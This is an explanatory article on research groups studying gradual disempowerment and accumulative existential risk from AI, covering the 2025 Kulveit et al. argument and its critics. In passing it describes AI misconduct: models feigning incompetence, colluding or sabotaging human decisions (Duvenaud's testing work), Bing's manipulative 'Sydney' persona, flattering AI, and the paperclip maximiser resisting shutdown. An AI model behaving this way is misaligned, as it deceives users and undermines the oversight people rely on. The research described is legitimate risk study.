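# Academic research groups studying gradual disempowerment and accumulative AI risk

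## The groups and the question they share

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces people in them, without any sudden seizure of power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) sets out the idea at length, and a small number of researchers at universities in Prague, Montreal, Toronto and Pittsburgh now work on it or on closely related questions. Much of the older writing on AI catastrophe describes an AI system, or a person using one, doing something drastic that soon ends human control. These researchers ask whether people could lose influence over the future through many small changes, each of which looked reasonable to whoever made it.

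For example, modern states raise much of their revenue from people who work, so they have a reason to keep those people healthy, educated and fairly content, whatever their leaders think of them. Suppose that AI systems come to do most of the paid work and the state gets most of its revenue from taxing AI profits. The government would then no longer lose revenue by neglecting its citizens, and a general strike would no longer stop very much. This could happen without a coup, a constitutional change or an AI disobeying its owner, and while citizens still vote and courts still sit. Kulveit and Douglas's team conclude that such a state would have little incentive to ensure its citizens' representation. They add that AI might also give the state unprecedented influence over culture and behaviour, which would make it harder for people to organise against the change.

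The example is more worrying if a government's good conduct depends more on its need for workers than on elections. It is hard to find out how much each matters, because no modern society has yet functioned without its people's work.

### The terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The second kind matters most here. In the example of the state, everyone may stay alive, and many may grow richer, while people gradually lose their power to decide anything.

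A societal system is a large structure, such as an economy, a culture or a state, that people act in and that shapes their future. Alignment is the degree to which a system produces what people want. Most AI researchers apply the term only to AI models, but Kulveit and colleagues also apply it to societal systems. They consider today's economies and states "fairly aligned", though they specify that this does not mean just, ethical, or satisfactory in every case. Alignment is explicit when people steer a system through deliberate acts such as voting, and implicit when the system serves people because it depends on their work and thought. A state funded by AI profits keeps its explicit alignment, at least formally, but loses its implicit alignment.

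People are disempowered, in the paper's sense, once they can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. Disempowerment becomes existential if it is both global and permanent.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes between decisive and accumulative existential risks from AI. A decisive risk comes about through one abrupt, overwhelming event, while an accumulative risk comes about when smaller harms build up and interact until a society passes a critical threshold. Gradual disempowerment is close to the accumulative kind, but the fit is not perfect. Accumulative risk begins with harms that someone could in principle notice and count, whereas disempowerment could proceed through a long economic boom in which hardly anyone felt harmed.

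### Prague

Jan Kulveit, one of the paper's two lead authors, works in the Alignment of Complex Systems group (ACS) at Charles University in Prague. He and Tomáš Gavenčiak, a theoretical computer scientist, formed its core when it started in 2022, with Mihaly Barasz and Gavin Leech as first collaborators. Kulveit came to the subject from physics, where he describes his work as research on phase transitions, networks and complex systems, fields in which small local interactions add up to abrupt or surprising behaviour of the whole. He took his doctorate at Charles University and, according to his profile at MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, was then a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He worked there on AI alignment, existential risk and "macrostrategy", the study of which large choices matter most for the long-run future.

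The academic group is based at a small interdisciplinary institute, which ACS calls the Center for Theoretical Studies and the university's directory lists as the Centre for Theoretical Study. Both men appeared in the directory in October 2025 and on the institute's *People* page in April 2026. Their colleagues there include phenomenologists, macroecologists, archaeologists, a mathematical physicist who studies phase transitions, and two economists interested in game theory. A nonprofit operates alongside the academic group, mainly to give it more flexibility and better pay.

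The founding announcement of the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group started from the idea of an alignment interface, the boundary between two systems with different goals. One such boundary lies between a developer and an AI model, and another between a company and a government. Researchers commonly study only one boundary, most often the one between the developer and the first very powerful AI, and some assume that a well-aligned AI would then solve the political problems. Kulveit and Gavenčiak thought it quite likely that the alignment problems at different boundaries interact strongly. An AI system that was good at modelling and persuading people would also affect politics and geopolitics, even if it were aligned with its developer.

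They gave three examples of what they wanted to study:

- Hierarchical agency, the relation between an agent made of other agents, such as a company, and its parts. Game theory has a great deal of mathematics for dealings between equals and, in their view, nothing as good for the dealings between a company and its own employees.
- Alignment with people who are at odds with themselves. If a person's wants conflict, "do what this person wants" has several meanings, and an AI that followed one of them might come under pressure to make the person more consistent.
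- Ecosystems of many AI services in which no single system has enough power to take over. Protecting people looks different there from protecting them against one strong machine.

The third of these is already close to gradual disempowerment, three years before the paper.

One commenter on the announcement disputed the starting point, replying that the boundary between AI developers and a single AI is vastly harder and more lethal than every other boundary, and that nobody was on course to solve it. If that is right, work on institutions is premature, because a society that loses control of its first very capable system would not go through a slow loss of influence. But the objection concerns which problem to work on first, so it does not refute the Prague group's claim for the case where developers keep individual systems obedient. Kulveit and colleagues later took up that case and argued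 that obedient systems would not be enough.

ACS has since widened its work to the behaviour of language models, the text-producing AI behind today's chatbots. In October 2025, ACS Research advertised for a "Gradual Disempowerment Research Fellow", who might do economic modelling, theory of many interacting agents or historical analysis. It also advertised two posts on what it calls the psychology of language models, including how such models see themselves and how ideologies spread between them. The jobs were in Prague, London or the San Francisco Bay Area, on contracts of one to two years. The advertisement refers to "a small team of polymaths" but gives no headcount.

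### Montreal and Toronto

The 2025 paper has two Canadian co-authors, both professors of machine learning who came to the question from research on individual AI systems.

David Krueger trained in deep learning in Montreal, where Yoshua Bengio was among his teachers, and taught at Cambridge from 2021 to 2024. He is now an assistant professor of computer science at the Université de Montréal and a core academic member of Mila, the Quebec AI institute, according to Mila's *David Scott Krueger*. He has also held a chair since 2025 in the national AI programme funded by the Canadian body CIFAR, according to CIFAR's *David Krueger*. Most of his academic research is technical and covers how AI systems learn and generalise, how alignment fails, and how to interpret what goes on inside a model. He also works in public advocacy. An AI Governance Club event page for his talk on the 2025 paper introduces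 him as the founder of Evitable, a nonprofit that aims to inform and organise the public about the large-scale risks of AI. Gradual disempowerment is one of several subjects he works on, but his interest in it is old, as he had written about the problems of many people and many AI systems years earlier.

David Duvenaud has moved further from his old subject. He has been at the University of Toronto since 2016 and is an associate professor in computer science and statistics, according to his June 2026 curriculum vitae. He first became known for pure machine learning, especially a 2018 paper on neural networks built as differential equations, which won a best-paper award at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. From June 2023 to October 2024 he worked at the AI company Anthropic, where he led a team of five that designed tests for its models. He has been co-chair of Toronto's Schwartz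 Reisman Institute for Technology and Society, which studies the social side of new technology, since 2024, when he also became the first holder of the institute's chair.

An abstract for one of Duvenaud's talks, on a University of Toronto page, suggests how his work on testing AI models led to his interest in institutions. In it, he says he will describe how his team at Anthropic tested for models that feign incompetence, collude or sabotage human decisions, and then discuss the main problems such tests don't address, particularly how to align institutions robustly with human interests. According to MATS's *David Duvenaud*, he now works mainly on "civilizational alignment", or how to keep states and institutions serving people after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.

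His publications also show how closely Toronto and Prague work together. Duvenaud, Kulveit and Raymond Douglas, the other lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, co-wrote *The Artificial Self*, a 2026 preprint on AI identity. Duvenaud and Douglas also helped write *Who's in Charge?*, a 2026 study of disempowerment in people's real use of language models. Reviewers judged the 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment* on its argument, because it had no data to check. It appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning as a position paper, a type of reviewed paper that argues for a view and need not report new results.

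### Philosophers and game theorists

Kasirzadeh, at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, argues that the accumulative route to catastrophe should be considered alongside the decisive one. She has some contact with the Canadian and Czech researchers. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* names her among the speakers for a December 2025 workshop, along with Deger Turan, a co-author of the disempowerment paper. Other writers have reached similar conclusions through different arguments. Collins, in *A gradual disempowerment reading list*, includes a 2025 paper by Krook on how human skills such as critical thinking, decision-making and social care might decay in a world with AGI. Krook focuses on what people are able to do, while Kulveit focuses on what the economy and the state still need them for. The two problems would reinforce each other, since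 people who are out of practice at making decisions are easier to leave out of them.

The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer directs the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL), also at Carnegie Mellon. Cooperative AI is the study of how AI systems and people with different interests can reach jointly better outcomes. Its main tool is game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Game theorists have new cases to study because AI agents can differ from human players in basic ways. For instance, a developer can run many copies of one agent, and one program may be able to read another's code before deciding how to act.

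FOCAL fits this list more loosely than the other groups do, because it studies cooperation in general, and a theorem about two programs in a game does not directly apply to parliaments or wages. *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that firms and governments will hand over decisions to AI because those that refuse will lose to those that agree. FOCAL's work is relevant because game theory is the standard way to work out when sensible choices by each party produce a result that none of them wanted.

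The groups offer different kinds of evidence. Some produce arguments, which can show that an outcome is possible and what it would depend on. Formal models make the assumptions exact and derive what follows from them. Experiments show how particular AI systems behave under set conditions, and records of real use show what people already do with these systems.

| Group or researcher | University | Discipline | Main output | Kind of evidence |
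|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACS (Kulveit, Gavenčiak) | Charles University, Prague | Complex systems, computer science | The 2025 paper by Kulveit and colleagues; work on hierarchical agency; studies of language models | Argument, formal model, experiment |
| David Krueger | Université de Montréal and Mila | Machine learning | Co-author of the 2025 paper; earlier work with Andrew Critch | Argument |
| David Duvenaud | University of Toronto, Schwartz Reisman Institute | Machine learning, statistics | Co-author of the 2025 paper and of *Who's in Charge?*; workshops | Argument, record of real use |
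| Atoosa Kasirzadeh | Carnegie Mellon University | Philosophy | The distinction between decisive and accumulative risk | Argument |
| FOCAL (Conitzer) | Carnegie Mellon University | Computer science, game theory | Results on cooperation between AI agents | Formal model |

### One foot outside the university

Several of these groups are only loosely academic. *Gradual Disempowerment* has six authors, who listed seven affiliations between them, only three of which are at universities. Two of the six listed no university. Douglas, who shares first authorship with Kulveit, listed Telic Research, and Turan listed the AI Objectives Institute, a nonprofit, and Metaculus, a forecasting platform. Nora Ammann listed ACS together with the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious and risky research. Collins counts the AI Objectives Institute as a group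 in its own right, with gradual disempowerment as one of its streams of work.

The field is small. *Aligning what?*, an entry in the Shallow Review survey of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of five to ten full-time people work on what, besides a single AI model, researchers should try to align. This is only a rough gauge of the academic groups, because it includes people outside universities, such as Emmett Shear and his company Softmax, and the entry's short list of names includes Kulveit but omits Krueger, Duvenaud and Conitzer. Still, with so few people working on a central agenda, one person's change of job may alter what gets studied.

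### Forerunners

Researchers were studying this question before it had its present name. Eric Drexler, also at the Future of Humanity Institute, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that advanced AI might arrive as a large collection of services, each built for a task, with no all-purpose agent at the centre. A year later, Andrew Critch and Krueger published *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, which sorted problems by how many people and how many AI systems are involved. They warned that a solution for the simplest case, one person and one AI system, would not carry over to the hardest, "multi/multi", in which there are many AI systems and many people with differing aims. In 2022 the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group listed both lines of work among those closest to its own. In 2023 Critch and Stuart Russell published a taxonomy of societal-scale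 risks from AI, organised by who is accountable for the harm. One category covers harm from AI that many different parties have built and used, so that no one in particular is responsible.

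## The 2025 argument for gradual disempowerment

In January 2025, Kulveit and colleagues published an argument made up of six claims. Some are about the present, some are about what would follow if conditions changed, and the last includes a judgement about what counts as a catastrophe.

| | Claim | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Economies, states and other societal systems respond to what people do and mostly give them what they want, though nothing guarantees this | Empirical |
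| 2 | They do so partly because people steer them on purpose, and partly because they need people's work and thought | Empirical, about causes |
| 3 | If these systems need people less, people will have less power to steer them, and the results may drift away from what people want | Conditional |
| 4 | Where these systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively | Conditional |
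| 5 | The systems depend on one another, so trouble in one can make the others worse | Empirical |
| 6 | If they drift far enough, especially together, people will no longer be able to command resources or influence outcomes, and this would be an existential catastrophe | Conditional, with a value judgement at the end |

Kulveit's team think that losing the ability to direct resources towards chosen ends would be an enormous loss of human potential, even if living standards never fell. This is a value judgement, and someone could accept that people will lose all influence and still think it a good outcome, provided that the machines looked after them well.

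The argument also depends on a forecast that isn't among the six claims. AI has to become better or cheaper than people at almost everything societies now need people for, and competition has to push organisations to use it. If this forecast is wrong, the third and fourth claims could both be true without leading to disempowerment. Much of the paper defends the forecast for the economy, culture and states in turn.

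### The economy

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US gross domestic product. Workers' pay accounts for about 60%, a share that has barely changed in over a century. Kulveit and colleagues infer from these figures that today's economy consists mainly of people producing things for other people. In their example, a consumer in a rich country can reliably buy a cup of coffee, even though the farmers, shippers and baristas who supply it act mostly out of self-interest. She can do so because she has money, which she gets mainly by doing work that is useful to somebody.

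Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving, washing clothes and arithmetic, and people moved on to work that the machines could not do. AI may be able to do that work too. If it does, income no longer goes mainly to workers, and households lose the spending power that lets them influence what the economy produces. Deliberate forms of pressure, such as strikes and boycotts, also weaken. For example, a harmful industry that people refuse to work for can use AI instead.

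Competition can force employers to automate even if they would prefer to keep their workers. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* describes an imaginary hammer manufacturer whose owner has known her employees' families for years. A rival buys robots that make cheaper hammers, and because most customers only want cheap hammers, she has to automate or close. Kulveit's team expect the same pressure to apply to business decisions. Once AI systems choose investments and suppliers faster and better than managers do, a firm that insists on human approval at each step falls behind its competitors.

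"Gradual Disempowerment" also describes two differences that favour AI from the start. A company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Hiring a person also brings minimum wages, safety rules, social security contributions and income tax, few of which have an equivalent for AI.

"Gradual Disempowerment" also describes anticipatory disinvestment, in which people invest less in human skills because they expect AI to replace them. The loss of skill can therefore begin before the AI is good enough to justify it. For example, a student who expects AI to do most translation in ten years has less reason to become a translator, and an agency has less reason to train her. Having fewer good translators then makes the switch to AI more necessary.

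Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich or get richer, through shares, state payments or a basic income, while their role in economic decisions shrinks. GDP grows quickly and little seems wrong. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a wealthy economy because AI-run operations outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Even then, some things, such as virtual entertainment, might stay cheap because cognitive work would cost very little.

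Wages could be a poor warning sign. In a simplified model in the paper, the share of tasks that only people can do falls to zero over a fixed period. Pay rises at first, then collapses before automation is complete. The model shows that a period of good pay would be compatible with the theory, but it assumes full automation, so it is not evidence that full automation will happen.

How much people lose depends heavily on who owns the capital. In an invented example, an economy produces 100 units of income a year, of which 60 go to workers and 40 to owners of capital. The richest tenth of households get a quarter of the wages and three-quarters of the capital income, and everyone else gets the rest. Then AI triples output to 300, while labour's share falls from 60% to 20%. A group's share of income is used here as a rough proxy for its influence over what the economy produces.

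| Case | Bottom nine-tenths of households | Richest tenth | Outside any household's control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 55 (55%) | 45 (45%) | 0 |
| After AI, same pattern of ownership | 105 (35%) | 195 (65%) | 0 |
| After AI, with half the capital income going to AI-run companies that no person really directs | 75 (25%) | 105 (35%) | 120 (40%) |
| After AI, with every household owning an equal share of capital | 261 (87%) | 39 (13%) | 0 |

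If ownership of capital stays the same, most households nearly double their income, but their share of total income falls by over a third. The influence they lose passes to the richest tenth. Humanity as a whole loses influence only if much of the capital escapes human direction, and even then most households have more money than before. The falling labour share therefore can't establish the paper's conclusion without a reason why owners would lose control of their capital.

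### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" to mean beliefs, practices and values as well as art and media. They treat it as an evolutionary process in which ideas and customs compete to spread, and the ones that spread are not always good for the people who hold them. But until now, every idea has needed people to hold and spread it. Useful ones, such as recipes or ways of settling a dispute, often spread because the communities that used them did well. A custom that ruined its community tended to disappear with it. This somewhat limited the harm culture could do, although plenty of cruel ideologies have lasted for a long time.

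AI systems can write, pass on and select cultural material themselves, so an ideology hostile to human life might no longer die out for lack of living believers. "Gradual Disempowerment" gives the early example of "Sydney", the volatile and sometimes manipulative personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text went into the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in Llama 3.1 405B, a model from a different company. The harm was small, but the pattern spread partly because language models could easily reproduce it.

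People have their own reasons to let this happen. AI companions can offer more patience and affection than friends and relatives can. Abstaining also gets harder as more of social life runs through AI, and people might eventually need AI to take part in some parts of culture, much as they now need lawyers to deal with the courts. Societies took decades to become wary of spam, online radicalisation and addictive feeds, and faster cultural change would leave them less time to learn to recognise new harms.

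Kulveit's team cite Indigenous peoples in North America as an example of relative disempowerment in culture. Many Indigenous artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever, but their cultures remain marginal in the states where they live. Human culture might likewise flourish while mattering less and less. In absolute disempowerment, people would no longer understand most of the culture around them, and AI-run movements would use people as a resource.

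Defining a cultural system's alignment by what people want is a problem because culture largely determines what they want. If AI-made culture changed people's wishes and then satisfied them, the system would count as well aligned. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge this but say one can still study how different cultural patterns affect human welfare. That may be right, but welfare is a different standard from wants, and they do not say how to measure it when the two differ.

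### States

Kulveit and colleagues examine two things governments need from people besides taxes. One is their service as police and soldiers. If a government mistreats them or their families too badly, they might overthrow it or stand aside while someone else does. Individual officers can also refuse orders. Automated surveillance and autonomous weapons would weaken both checks and might let a government stop protests before they begin.

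People write, interpret and enforce the law, and they use discretion at each stage. If AI systems took over drafting and interpreting it, the law could become too complex for citizens to use without AI help. Politicians might still vote on bills but ask an AI what to propose, how to word it and what the existing law means.

"Gradual Disempowerment" uses history to argue that it matters whether states need their people. It follows the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they relied on their people for labour, taxes and military service. The need for skilled workers and willing soldiers gave governments a reason to build schools and extend political rights. South Korea and Taiwan invested in education under autocratic rule and became democracies within about two generations.

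States have strong incentives to adopt AI. A government that relies on human soldiers and planners may fall behind rivals that don't. AI administrators would also cost less and work faster than civil servants and, if the government could control them, they would take no bribes and build no power bases of their own. Rulers would welcome administrators without their own power bases, but officials who can object or resign help protect everyone else.

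### Why one system may fail to correct another

If the economy stops serving people, voters in a democracy could demand that the state tax and regulate it. Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that this would be enough.

The systems can influence one another. For decades, tobacco companies used their money to shape policy and public attitudes to smoking. AI companies already have a financial reason to oppose some regulation, and they will have more money to oppose it with as they grow.

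Fixing a problem in one system can also create a weakness in another. If the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people are fed and housed, but they depend on a state that no longer depends on their work. This turns an economic problem into a political one by giving the state leverage over its citizens. Similarly, a state that could protect people from manipulative AI-made culture could also decide what they read. Giving voters more direct control over the state would make politics more vulnerable to any harmful changes in culture.

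Finally, the incentives to use AI exist in all three systems at once, so there may be none left working well enough to correct the others.

These are good reasons to think a correction might fail, but they don't show that it will. The most detailed response to the paper is *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) by Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could help small groups seize power. Davidson asks why three systems that start out serving people wouldn't reinforce one another to keep doing so. One of the paper's authors replied that the feedback could go either way. In this author's worst case, the prevailing view would be that it is good to give AI as much power as possible, as quickly as possible. Davidson accepted that ordinary economic competition could shift culture in that direction even if people kept their wealth.

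### Measuring and slowing it

Kulveit's team want statisticians to track AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital. They would also measure how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much money those systems spend without supervision. For culture, they propose measuring how much widely consumed content people still create, and how common and how deep relationships with AI have become. Their indicators for states include AI's role in legal work and policing, and the complexity of legislation, which is a rough guide to whether people can still understand the laws.

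Some of this would be fairly easy to collect, but the results would be hard to interpret. Laws grew complicated long before AI, for example, and an AI system that makes a company's decisions might be doing exactly what its shareholders want. "Gradual Disempowerment" acknowledges that many of these systems have no outside reference point for judging how well aligned they are. It lists the difference between helpful assistance and harmful displacement as an open research question, and some of its authors later listed projects on problems like this.

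As preventive measures, "Gradual Disempowerment" suggests requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AI ownership of assets, taxing AI revenue progressively, and encouraging norms against AI that acts too independently. It presents these measures as likely to be mostly stopgaps. Each gives up some of the value that AI could produce, and the more value a measure gives up, the harder companies will try to avoid it. A country that adopts strict limits alone may become poorer and weaker than its neighbours.

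Other proposals would make people more effective through faster and more representative democratic procedures, better forecasting tools, and AI delegates that argue for a person's interests as quickly as the systems they deal with. In the longer run, Kulveit and colleagues hope for a science of "ecosystem alignment", which would study how to keep a whole society of people and AI systems serving human values. They write that no one has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment, and that they lack even a compelling picture of success.

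### Oil states, Norway and Australia

For Kulveit and colleagues, the closest real parallel to a state that doesn't need its people's work is the rentier state, which gets most of its income from natural resources, usually oil. They write that low taxes in such states give citizens less reason to take part in politics, and that the government can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. Kulveit told CBS News that oil states tend to be authoritarian because they don't need most citizens' taxes and votes. He expects that states that run their economies and armies on AI could become authoritarian for the same reason.

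Norway is an obvious counterexample, since it has earned enormous sums from oil and remains a democracy. Australia is also a democracy and has exported minerals on a large scale for generations, but its government has always taxed ordinary workers, so it was never fully a rentier state. *Tackling the Resource Curse*, by the intergovernmental pro-democracy organisation International IDEA, describes one explanation, which is that countries such as Norway and Chile managed their resources well because they had strong legal systems and capable state administrations. Norway had both, and a long-established democracy, before companies struck oil there in 1969.

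The comparison therefore supports a weaker claim than Kulveit's. Income that doesn't depend on citizens seems to help unaccountable rulers stay unaccountable, but it seems to do much less to undo a strong democracy. Political scientists still disagree about how much of this pattern oil itself explains. If the weaker claim is right, countries with solid courts and parliaments could rely on AI profits and remain democratic, much as Norway has with oil.

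But Norway still needs its citizens to staff its hospitals, ministries and army, and to do most of the work outside the oil industry. Even the most repressive oil state needs guards who turn up for duty. AI could remove all these needs at once, so the Norwegian case covers only a small part of the change that "Gradual Disempowerment" describes. The Gulf monarchies may better show what the result would look like. Several give their citizens generous benefits and very little political power, which resembles relative disempowerment far more than destitution.

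### Could people with loyal AI keep their share?

AI safety researchers use the term "strategy-stealing assumption" for the idea that if everyone has an equally capable AI that is loyal to its user, each person should keep roughly the share of wealth and influence she began with, because her AI can do whatever a rival does to gain more. If the assumption holds, people who own something when the change begins can keep their power even if they are no longer useful.

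Davidson applies similar reasoning to the economy. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they earn wages, companies can cheaply make more of them, so competition pushes wages down towards the cost of running the AI, and the AI can't save. If the systems somehow earn more than that, governments can tax away more than half of it and give the money to people. He concludes that economic power would become very concentrated, but people would still hold it.

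Kulveit answered him in the comments, arguing that index funds may not capture the gains when technology is transforming the economy, because much of the new wealth may arise in companies that savers don't own. He added that property rights look solid in Britain or the United States only because a state enforces them, so owners ultimately depend on the state. A person can also officially receive income without having any say over it. Britain's tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, though the king no longer decides what to collect and how to spend it, as he did centuries ago.

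Davidson replied that property already depends entirely on the state. Another participant answered that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, whereas a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. In a world without paid work, everyone would be in the pensioner's position. The same participant noted that in 2025 most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good their advice. This hinders ordinary savers, but another commenter observed that it would restrict AI systems at least as much. It would mainly favour the rich people who are allowed to invest, as Davidson had concluded.

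History offers some support for the idea that owners can lose out. In Robert Wiblin's interview *David Duvenaud on why 'aligned AI' could still kill democracy* (2025), Duvenaud recalls that English aristocrats had land and political connections before the Industrial Revolution but mostly missed out on the new wealth. He also mentions kings, who went from absolute power to a ceremonial role. A commenter on Davidson's notes objected that kings gave way because of revolutions and the fear of more, which looks more like an AI takeover than a gradual loss of power. The aristocrats are the better example, since their share of national wealth fell without anyone having to seize their estates. Still, they had no adviser who understood factories as well as the factory owners did, which they would have had under the strategy-stealing assumption.

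The assumption has another weakness that money doesn't fix. Duvenaud argued in a discussion of the paper that even if every person had a fully loyal AI, this might fail to solve problems that require everyone to act together. He imagines neighbouring states in an arms race, each with a superb AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate peace, or they might find cleverer ways to make threats and commit themselves in advance, so that the race continues. He says he isn't certain whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. Davidson adds that voting also undermines the assumption. A small group that invests wisely can keep its share of wealth, but that strategy won't help if a majority votes to hand everything to AI.

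### Would anyone keep control?

Davidson's main objection is that he thinks the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either need misaligned AI, meaning AI that doesn't serve the people it works for, or leave a small group of people in charge. He agrees that a state that no longer needs its citizens' work may neglect them, but he doesn't see why the presidents of the United States and China and the heads of a few AI companies would lose power too. These leaders could ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading, and they are few enough to make a deal with each other. He guesses that a future in which AI is aligned and everybody still loses power is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

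The first disagreement is about what "aligned" means. In his reply, Kulveit takes it to mean roughly that an AI does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between those wants without gross errors. He believes gradual disempowerment can happen with such AI. If "aligned" instead means carrying out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection, he agrees that the problem goes away, but nobody is close to building such a system.

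Kulveit also rejects the idea of a few dozen people controlling states and large companies. A leader often serves the organisation more than she directs it. AI systems in a government could be loyal to the institution, in which case officials would end up approving decisions they no longer make. The systems could instead be loyal to the president personally, but that would turn a republic into a dictatorship, which both the state and its citizens would fight. Davidson asked why the officials wouldn't foresee this and change the AI's goals. Kulveit's example of monarchs doesn't settle the question, because kings could not reprogram their parliaments as officials might reprogram an AI.

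Another co-author answered more directly that a leader might knowingly accept a bargain in which he stays rich and powerful for a hundred years and his AI then takes over. Once some people accept such terms, others have to do the same or lose their position before the hundred years are up. On this account, this could happen without anyone misunderstanding anything, but only if the leaders care little about what happens after them.

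Davidson has two reasons for not working on the problem yet. A slow process gives people time to study it and respond, with AI to help them. And slightly misaligned AI may not stay misaligned for long, since millions of fast AI researchers would be working on alignment. Kulveit and colleagues had already argued that this process damages the usual means of correction, because the voters, officials and media that would have to react are the ones losing influence. Whether Davidson is right depends on whether people notice the problem while they still have enough influence to respond.

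Davidson also faults the paper for being abstract, and wanted to see specific trade-offs that might lead to everyone losing power. A commenter on Kulveit and colleagues' post announcing the paper had asked for the same thing. Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also discusses the mechanisms, and criticises Kasirzadeh's account too. Davidson tried to supply a scenario himself, in which about twenty leading AI companies compete, users prefer AI that flatters them, and firms drop truthful models because these make the firms look bad. People come to believe that letting AI pursue its own aims is fine, and they treat warnings as insults. He found this more convincing than he had expected, and now accepts that AI that is misaligned but doesn't seek power is a distinct danger, though he still rates it well below the other two.

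If he is right that a small group would keep control, the paper's sixth claim is not true of all humanity. Most people would still have lost their influence without a coup. But the remedy would be different, because laws on ownership and competition could restrain the identifiable people who benefit.

### Will people stay useful?

All of these disputes rest on the assumption that AI will replace people in most work. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, rejects that assumption for the foreseeable future. He explained his view in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning, where the disempowerment paper had appeared a year earlier. The keynote builds on *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay in which he and Sayash Kapoor compare AI in importance to the Industrial Revolution and expect its effects to arrive at a similar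 pace.

Narayanan divides the process into four stages. Researchers improve the models, companies build products on them, early users experiment, and finally whole organisations and industries restructure. He expects this last stage to take decades, and says it has hardly begun even in software engineering, where programmers took up AI early. As evidence, he cites factory owners who first tried swapping their steam engines for electric generators and gained little. The large gains came about 40 years later, after they had redesigned factories around the assembly line and changed how they trained and hired workers. He expects attempts to use AI as a "drop-in" replacement for workers to disappoint similarly.

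He also argues that AI will amplify what people can do, and he urges them to develop judgement, taste and skills that complement it. He thinks that jobs will change radically, but that no laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work.

Complementarity counts against Kulveit and colleagues' argument because, if people remain necessary, states and firms will go on needing them and the condition in the third claim will never be met. Slowness alone doesn't count against it, since the process they describe could also take a long time. Their comparison of AI with earlier machines offers an answer to complementarity. Electricity couldn't do the new jobs it created, but an AI that can do the old work may be able to do the new work as well. It might even help redesign the factory, which would shorten the delay that Narayanan relies on. Narayanan allows for this, because he presents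 his framework as valid only until some break with the past, such as AI systems that rapidly improve their own successors.

Narayanan and Kulveit also disagree about how much choice people have. Narayanan warns AI researchers against simply accepting that machines will do much of their work, and wants them to set clear boundaries. In Kulveit's account, competitors who set no boundaries overtake those who do. A profession with strong licensing rules, such as medicine or law, could probably reserve certain tasks for people for a long time within one country. It is less clear whether it could do so while foreign rivals automated the same work. The history of electricity provides little guidance here, because no factory ever had to choose between using electric power and keeping people in charge.

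## Philosophical accounts of decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) described another slow route to catastrophe a year before Kulveit and colleagues published theirs. She argues that harms many people already worry about, such as disinformation, cyberattacks and mass surveillance, could weaken societies until a shock they would once have survived destroys them. The paper appeared as a preprint in January 2024 and in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025.

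### The two hypotheses

Kasirzadeh contrasts two claims about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe:

- **The decisive hypothesis** is that existential risks from artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, "concern the possibility of abrupt large-scale events" that kill everyone or leave humanity's potential in unrecoverable decline.
- **The accumulative hypothesis** is that existential risks from AI result from many smaller disruptions. Over time these weaken "systemic resilience until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse".

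Her main example of the decisive kind is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, a superintelligent system whose only goal is to make paperclips. The example relies on the idea that a system's intelligence doesn't determine its goals, so a highly intelligent machine could have a trivial one. It also relies on the idea that almost any goal gives a system reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. The machine might therefore kill the people who could stop it and turn everything else into paperclips.

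As evidence that researchers think of catastrophe this way, Kasirzadeh quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote in 2020 that any genuine existential catastrophe has to be "the decisive moment of human history". He specified that he meant a single event, not a combination of events that is bad in total. This supports her reading, but a decisive moment need not have sudden causes. It could be the point after which recovery is impossible, however long a society took to reach it. The accumulative hypothesis also includes such a point, because it ends with a triggering event.

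The two hypotheses therefore differ mainly in whether the power of the system that strikes (decisive) or the weakness of the society (accumulative) explains the disaster. In the accumulative case, many different shocks might have had the same result. Ord drew a similar contrast between nuclear war, which could be sudden, and climate change, which adds up from everyone's choices. Kasirzadeh says that nobody had applied this contrast to existential risk from AI.

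### How small harms could add up

Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis, a method for studying how the connected parts of a system affect one another. Engineers and ecologists have used it to study power cuts and climate tipping points. She follows a disturbance through four stages.

Accumulative risk starts with a small problem, such as a software bug in one AI model. The problem then spreads between connected systems, as when one trading error sets off a chain of automated trades. It grows when other systems build on the faulty output, or when the effects return to their source and strengthen it. Finally, the whole system passes a threshold and changes abruptly, like glass that cracks under rising pressure.

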